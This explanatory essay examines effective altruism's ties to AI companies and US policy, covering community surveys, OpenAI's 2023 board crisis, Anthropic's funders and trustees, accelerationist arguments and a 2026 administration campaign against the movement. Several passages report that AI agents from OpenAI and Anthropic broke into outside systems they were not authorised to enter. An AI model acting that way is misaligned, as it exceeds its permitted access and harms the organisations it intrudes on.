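### Members' own complaints

Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* gives the best evidence of how many members shared the reformers' concerns. The survey covered 398 people between December 2023 and January 2024, and 304 of them gave reasons for being dissatisfied with the community.

| Reason | Share who called it very important |
|---|---|
| How the movement chooses between causes | 22% |
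| Leadership | 20% |
| Justice, equity, inclusion and diversity | 19% |
| Scandals | 18% |
| Too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism | 16% |

No single complaint dominated. Thirteen per cent of respondents named FTX as a very important reason, 3 per cent named scandals about harassment and under 1 per cent named Wytham Abbey. When Rethink Priorities also counted less important reasons, justice and diversity came first, at 38 per cent. This figure may be too high, because some respondents came from a forum post that also advertised a survey about harassment, and they were more likely to mention the subject. But people who had left in disgust were unlikely to answer.

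Respondents' average satisfaction was 6.77 out of 10, slightly lower than just after FTX collapsed. Thirty-one per cent had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects. Forty-one per cent agreed that the movement had a leadership vacuum, and 22 per cent disagreed. Forty-six per cent wanted the movement to change more than it already had in response to FTX, while 26 per cent did not.

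Many members supported change in general, but Rethink Priorities did not ask about the reformers' plan to take control of grants away from the funders. The answers to its questions about trust suggest that many members would not have backed the plan. Most respondents trusted Open Philanthropy, the plan's main target, and they trusted it considerably more than the Centre for Effective Altruism.

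## Influence on AI, the Trump administration's attack and public opinion

Members who wanted a vote on Open Philanthropy's grants thought the organization had too much power over the movement. Outsiders have gone further and accused effective altruists of using their money and contacts to steer AI companies and governments. Many of these contacts are easy to document because funders publish their grants and companies name their directors. It takes more evidence to show that the contacts changed what a company or government did.

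### The OpenAI grant and the dismissal of Sam Altman

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and Holden Karnofsky joined its board. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) uses the grant to illustrate the movement's part in the AI race. Open Philanthropy wrote at the time that it expected the partnership to matter more than the money, but the grant was also large relative to the roughly $130 million in total donations that OpenAI says it received as a charity.

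Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, also advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it published the grant, so it can't be accused of hiding them, but whether Karnofsky could judge the grant impartially remains an open question.

The board seat doesn't seem to have given Karnofsky much control. While he held it, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. He left in 2021, the year Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, co-founded a competitor. Some people who work on AI safety think OpenAI has sped up the race to build AGI. If they are right, the grant may have added to the danger Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce.

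On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Many commentators blamed effective altruism, with some reason. Of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at a Georgetown University research centre that it funded, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of the British arm of Effective Ventures. During the crisis the board asked Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to start Anthropic, about merging the two companies, and he declined. The New York Times reported that Toner told OpenAI's executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission.

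But Toner and McCauley were only two of six directors. They needed the votes of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, and neither had a known role in the movement. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Toner has said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

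The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the board that replaced them. It concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman, that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal, and that his conduct did not require it. OpenAI published only a summary, and the new board had an interest in calming things down. Still, Sutskever's testimony supports this account. Directors who think AI could kill everyone have more reason than most to insist on an honest chief executive, so Toner and McCauley's beliefs may have made them readier to act, but the complaint came from Altman's senior staff.

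People online discussed the crisis in much grander terms. Stanusch and Rogers (2026), in *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, mapped posts on X and LinkedIn about the firing and rehiring. Longtermism was one of the dominant themes, along with mixed feelings about regulation and a tendency to portray technology leaders as saints. The study explains how the dismissal came to look like a battle between philosophies, but onlookers' posts are not evidence of why four directors voted to fire Altman.

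### Anthropic and its founders' denials

The movement's ties to Anthropic are much stronger. Jaan Tallinn, who had also lent money to Alameda, led Anthropic's first investment round of $124 million in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried invested about $500 million the following year. FTX's bankruptcy estate later sold those shares for roughly $1.3 billion, which helped repay FTX's customers. According to Scribner, TIME found "deep EA ties" among Anthropic's early staff as well as its funders.

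Anthropic also has an unusual body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose a majority of its directors. Puel (2026), in *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?*, sees an echo of longtermism in the name. The trustees are better evidence than the name. The first five, whom Anthropic announced in 2023, were:

- Zachary Robinson, then running the American arm of Effective Ventures
- Paul Christiano, Karnofsky's former housemate
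- Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell
- Kanika Bahl, whose charity Evidence Action had received large grants on GiveWell's recommendation
- Jason Matheny, who had introduced Toby Ord to the health measures he used to compare charities

The membership has changed since, but at the outset people from the movement or close to it held every seat.

Anthropic's leaders nevertheless deny belonging to the movement, and *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) collects several of their denials. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the document setting out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he is not a member.

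These denials may be sincere, but they reveal little about Anthropic's ties to effective altruism. The movement has no membership list, so nobody can be a formal member. Dario Amodei signed Giving What We Can's pledge and worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's 2011 post on expected value. Askell was once married to William MacAskill, and Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. Many people in the movement have also dropped the name, so the Amodeis' dislike of it is not unusual. Anthropic also has strong commercial reasons to avoid the label, because of FTX and the Trump administration.

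Effective altruism gave Anthropic early money, staff and a good part of its outlook, but it is much less clear that the movement directs the company now. Most of Anthropic's later capital came from Amazon, Google and ordinary investors, who expect a return. Some effective altruists think Anthropic should not be building such powerful AI systems.

### Fellows and candidates in Washington

Since 2022 the Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed people who know about AI and biotechnology in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and has paid their salaries. Open Philanthropy was its main early funder. In October 2023 Politico reported that this money was supporting more than a dozen AI fellows, some in offices drafting AI legislation. Congress has long accepted fellows from scientific societies on similar terms, and Horizon has said that the host offices direct its fellows'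 work. But an overworked senator will probably rely on a free AI adviser, and a funder can influence policy by selecting the fellows, even if it gives them no instructions.

Jacob Metcalf, who directs an AI programme at the research institute Data & Society, gave a larger figure in a discussion published in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). He said that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits were spending $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how many other views of AI this crowded out. He did not explain where the number came from. If it is right, the sum is large for fellowships but small compared with the industry's political spending. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investor Marc Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Anthropic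 has since given $20 million to an opposing group.

In 2022 Carrick Flynn, who had worked on pandemics and AI policy, ran for Congress in Oregon. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) describes him as the movement's first political candidate. A committee that Bankman-Fried financed spent more than $10 million on the Democratic primary, but Flynn lost to the more experienced Andrea Salinas. The article reports that many Oregonians found his priorities "far-fetched and foreign".

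The movement's policy successes have also been fragile. *Existential Risk*, Kalish's student thesis on the years 2015 to 2024, examines why people who worry about AI safety failed to gain lasting influence over policy in the United States and China, and attributes this mainly to competition between the two powers. American officials were receptive under President Biden, but political divisions and pressure for deregulation then weakened the effort. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. If the movement had controlled American AI policy, it would not have lost that control so easily.

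### An ethnography of AI safety

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, is the most detailed outside study of how these ideas spread. Ahmed had known people in the movement since her graduate studies at Berkeley and saw them as a tight-knit group on the edge of academia. In 2022 she expected Bankman-Fried's money to change that, and the team began by looking at the FTX Future Fund's grants. They asked how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself "through social, intellectual, and organizational practices".

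Their main concept is the "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They looked for one in online forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and competitions with cash prizes. According to Princeton CITP, the university centre where they worked, a linked project examined the daily work of people in AI alignment.

Ahmed and colleagues concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk had merged into a single AI safety community. A typical recruit is a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, asks for careers advice and takes a job at an AI company. Members work across the industry, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas reach people who have never heard of the community's forums. They publish much of their research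 online without formal review, and others quickly build on it.

Ahmed said in interviews that some computer science professors used FTX grants to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and never asked what the donor believed. Other people wearing the movement's T-shirts told her they liked the community but not all its ideas. She and her colleagues had also seen forum users advise each other not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she said the community "wasn't that big" in 2022 but was very well funded.

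The study is good evidence of how the field recruits and trains people, but weaker evidence of how unified they are. The team started from one funder's list of grantees, so it would naturally find that funding connects them, and it chose four places where committed members gather. By design, the study does not examine AI ethics, the neighbouring field that concentrates on present harms such as biased hiring software, so it cannot show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. Ahmed is also openly critical of the community, describing its "hype" and "manufactured urgency". That doesn't make her observations wrong, but a sympathetic observer might have described some of the same habits as friendship and enthusiasm.

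Later work partly supports this account. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the field's path as "heavily influenced" by effective altruism, and its analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that safety researchers and ethics researchers both mostly collaborate within their own camps. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. With ten papers and a single coder, the study is only a pilot. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, note that the field has broadened since Ahmed and others criticised it, and now includes more work on governance and on how people and institutions use AI.

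Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* presents the separation from universities as a tradeoff. By building their own institutions, researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's bad habits but perhaps lost some of its strengths. However, few AI researchers were interested at first, so waiting for universities to take up the subject would have meant a long delay.

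### The case for building faster

The first organised opposition in Silicon Valley took its name as a parody. Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", began online in 2022 and became fashionable in 2023. Its best-known voice was "Beff Jezos", whom Forbes identified that December as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Accelerationists argue roughly as follows:

1. Life and intelligence spread because they are good at capturing energy and using it to grow, and technology continues this process.
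2. Free competition directs the process better than any planner could.
3. A government or company strong enough to stop others from building AI would itself be the greatest danger.
4. People should therefore build AI quickly and spread it widely.

The first step is the weakest. Even if physics favours whatever grows, that does not make growth good, since cancer grows too. The third step deserves to be taken seriously, because whoever controlled an international authority that licensed every large AI system would have a great deal of power. MacAskill partly agrees with this step, since he lists among the main dangers that a small group could use AI to seize power.

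Andreessen gave the movement a more practical argument in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023). He wrote that slowing AI down would cost lives that AI could have saved, called this "a form of murder", and listed "existential risk" among the enemy's ideas. This is a claim about counterfactual impact, the sort that effective altruists make. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. A year's delay would then cost 30 million lives. Extinction would kill the 8 billion people now alive, so even counting only them, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 10 per cent could easily believe that it would, but someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent could not. Accelerationists and effective altruists disagree mainly about the probability of extinction, and much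 less about the value of saving lives.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI "czar" and still advises him, argues that groups with ties to effective altruism form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and press for rules that would handicap the United States in its competition with China. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightens lawmakers into passing rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot.

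Companies do sometimes seek regulation for this reason, and Anthropic would probably cope with heavy rules better than a firm of ten people. But the theory doesn't explain why Bostrom and Yudkowsky were warning about AI long before Anthropic existed, when they had nothing to sell, or why Anthropic would accept years of conflict with the government that regulates it.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the armed forces, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). Whoever is right about the risks of AI, an elected government can fairly object when a supplier decides how the military may use a weapon, though the supplier is equally free to refuse the sale.

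### September and October 2026

The campaign against the movement began after the leaders of several AI companies, unusually, agreed that development should slow. AI agents had hacked outside organisations in several incidents that summer. Dario Amodei called for companies to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made similar calls.

Trump rejected the idea at once. On 14 September he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". On social media he compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and to his own impeachments. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) calls Trump's position an "accelerationist AI doctrine" and connects it with All-In, the podcast Sacks co-hosts. Nolan and Forlini report that the position stems from worries that regulation would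 let China catch up and that a slowdown would bring down a stock market that had risen on AI shares.

That same week @DoWCTO, the account of the Department of War's chief technology officer, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the country would remain "AI DOMINANT". Emil Michael, the under secretary who holds that office, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", and called it dangerous. On 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy in a wider campaign of pro-AI images online.

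The following week, a memo circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The adviser wrote that effective altruists had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network. A section headed "The Anthropic knot" described their family and professional ties, including Daniela's marriage to the former head of a philanthropy that funds AI safety. The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism, rights for "digital minds" and Bankman-Fried, but did not connect any of them directly to Dario Amodei.

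Its most quoted line accuses the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and possible machine minds over Americans. Each charge distorts something real:

| Charge | What lies behind it | What the adviser omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners over citizens | Effective altruists count everyone's wellbeing equally, and GiveWell's main charities work abroad | Equal weight is not priority; a dollar saves more lives in poorer countries |
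| Shrimp over families | Some members fund work to make shrimp farming less cruel | All animals together got about a tenth of the movement's money in 2025 |
| Future people over the living | Strong longtermists do put the far future first | About half of the money in 2025 went to global health |
| Machine minds over Americans | MacAskill and others want to know whether AI systems can be harmed | Studying a question does not commit anyone to an answer |

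The claim about the Amodeis is also half true. Dario Amodei was in the movement's circle early on, but others founded GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his warnings about AI. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting with the president because "Dario's a little too weird". With congressional elections in November, attacking an odd-sounding philosophy was more convenient than confronting public fear of AI.

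Newspapers repeated the attack. The New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". In October The Economist took the opposite view in a special issue, with a cover, an editorial, a long report and a reply by MacAskill.

### The movement's replies and critics on the left

On 20 October Singer answered that the administration was attacking a movement it did not understand. He contrasted the lives that bednets save with the government's cuts to foreign aid, which he said had probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. He said he was not an "AI doomer". But effective altruists had warned a decade earlier that AI might not do what people wanted, and he thought the recent hacks by agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had proved them right.

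The hacks support the warning in that form, since agents broke into systems they were not authorised to enter. They are much weaker evidence that AI will wipe out humanity, the belief Trump called a hoax. Singer also wrote that effective altruists had "inspired" AI leaders to call for a slower pace. Sacks makes a similar claim, but Singer is proud of that influence.

Robinson, speaking for the Centre for Effective Altruism, was more conciliatory in an interview with the news agency AFP, republished by eNCA. He said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that the movement could explain them better. He saw the scrutiny as an opportunity because people had become curious. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no spokesperson, though this meant that "sometimes the story doesn't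 get told". Explaining the ideas better suits people who have misunderstood them, but it has little to offer someone who understands that effective altruists give a Kenyan child the same weight as an American one and objects to that.

Critics on the left took neither side. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, mocked the administration for its hostility to "both effectiveness and altruism" but argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement to justify an oligarchy of their own. Some of the rich have certainly used it that way, Bankman-Fried above all, but the argument fits the elite in general less well, because Andreessen, Sacks and Huang all sided against the movement in 2026. Some Democrats also dislike effective altruism. A party donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

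An older left-wing criticism goes further than Sacks does. In the discussion with Hendrix, Émile Torres argued that the profit motive explains at most half of the race to build AGI, because the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic got the idea from the same circles that now warn about it. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI. People who feared the technology also helped start the companies that build it. Torres's further claim, that hardly anyone would be discussing AGI today without these ideologies, is doubtful. Computer scientists had wanted to build machines with human-level intelligence since the 1950s, and once large language models worked, Google and Microsoft had strong commercial reasons to pursue them.

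In the same discussion, Ahmed argued that each hearing on speculative dangers takes lawmakers' time away from problems whose solutions can already be tested. Hendrix recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer had gone round a room of experts asking each for a "p(doom)", the probability that AI will end in catastrophe. Nobody has measured how much attention other problems lost as a result. Ahmed's objection was also stronger in 2024, before AI agents had broken into real companies.

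### Whether anyone coordinates it

Sacks and the memo describe a coordinated operation that turns donors' money into legislation. Several facts fit that description. Most of the movement's money for catastrophic risks comes from Coefficient Giving. The same few people have married, shared houses and sat on each other's boards. Ahmed observed that some members advised hiding their connection to the movement, which makes outsiders' suspicion reasonable.

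But coordinated control would require people to follow a common plan, and they don't have one on the most important questions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what their field should do. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is AI that takes over in pursuit of its own goals. But the interviewer found more opposition to such views than expected, and the field was more divided than an outsider might infer.

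*What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* draws on seventeen interviews in which experts listed the field's mistakes. One reader noticed that the list seemed to come from two camps complaining about each other. Some experts wanted AI safety to be less theoretical, less insular and less extreme, and to stop calling for a pause in AI development. Others wanted it to be more independent of the leading AI companies and to do more on policy. The interviews cannot show how large each camp is, but the public record confirms that both exist. Yudkowsky wants to stop the research that Anthropic was founded to do, and he has protested outside OpenAI's offices.

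Shared funding and friendship can make people similar without anyone giving orders. A funder supports projects it finds convincing, its grantees hire people who have read the same books, and those people later advise the funder. The result can look like a plan from outside, and as with a plan, a mistaken assumption can spread through the whole field before anyone employed in it has reason to question it. The OpenAI crisis shows how little central control there was. Two directors from the movement's circle helped dismiss one of the industry's most important chief executives, apparently without preparing for the staff's reaction, and lost their own seats within a week.

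The September appeals for a slowdown are also weak evidence of coordination. Altman had no obligation to the movement after 2023, and Musk and Hassabis run companies that compete with Anthropic. All of them had seen AI agents break into outside systems, which gave them a common reason to speak regardless of what they had read years before.

The movement's opponents have also organised. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that someone had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X, over more than a year, to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most did not disclose payment. One post that did named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman, Andreessen and Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, which campaigns against AI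 companies, and its conclusion about the payments is not certain. Still, undisclosed money and close personal ties should be judged by the same standard on both sides of this argument.

### What the public knows and thinks

Before FTX collapsed, very few Americans knew what effective altruism was. *How many people have heard of effective altruism* reports a Rethink Priorities survey of 6,130 people in April 2022, weighted to match the adult population. Because people often claim to recognise terms they have never met, the survey also checked whether respondents could explain the term. By a lenient standard 6.7 per cent had heard of effective altruism, and by a strict one 2.6 per cent had. In a discussion of the survey, one of the researchers added that people who distrust the absolute figures can still compare them with those for other terms, since respondents exaggerate their familiarity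 with those too.

The collapse made Bankman-Fried famous, but it does not seem to have turned the public against effective altruism. In a YouGov poll that commentators cited after the scandal, 67 per cent of respondents approved of effective altruism, as did 81 per cent of those who had heard of it. Few people could explain the term in 2022, so many of the 67 per cent were probably reacting to a short description or an appealing name. Fewer people would probably approve if a poll mentioned concern for shrimp or for people who will live in a million years.

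Public concern about AI is much better established. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Singer cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than two-thirds expressed concern about how fast AI was developing. On the danger of AI, most Americans were closer to the effective altruists than to their president. They had not necessarily learned this concern from the movement, which most of them probably could not have described. Fear of AI appears to have grown after the administration began its campaign, but news of the hacks is a more likely cause than the campaign.

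The Economist's October report included a newer poll on the movement. Singer writes that the poll found effective altruism "enjoys majority support" among people familiar with its tenets, but he gives neither the percentage nor the question. "Familiar" could describe people who already knew of the movement, who are few and unusually well educated, or people who had just read a pollster's summary of it. Majority support in the first group would be weak evidence of what voters in general think, and support in the second would depend on what the summary left out.
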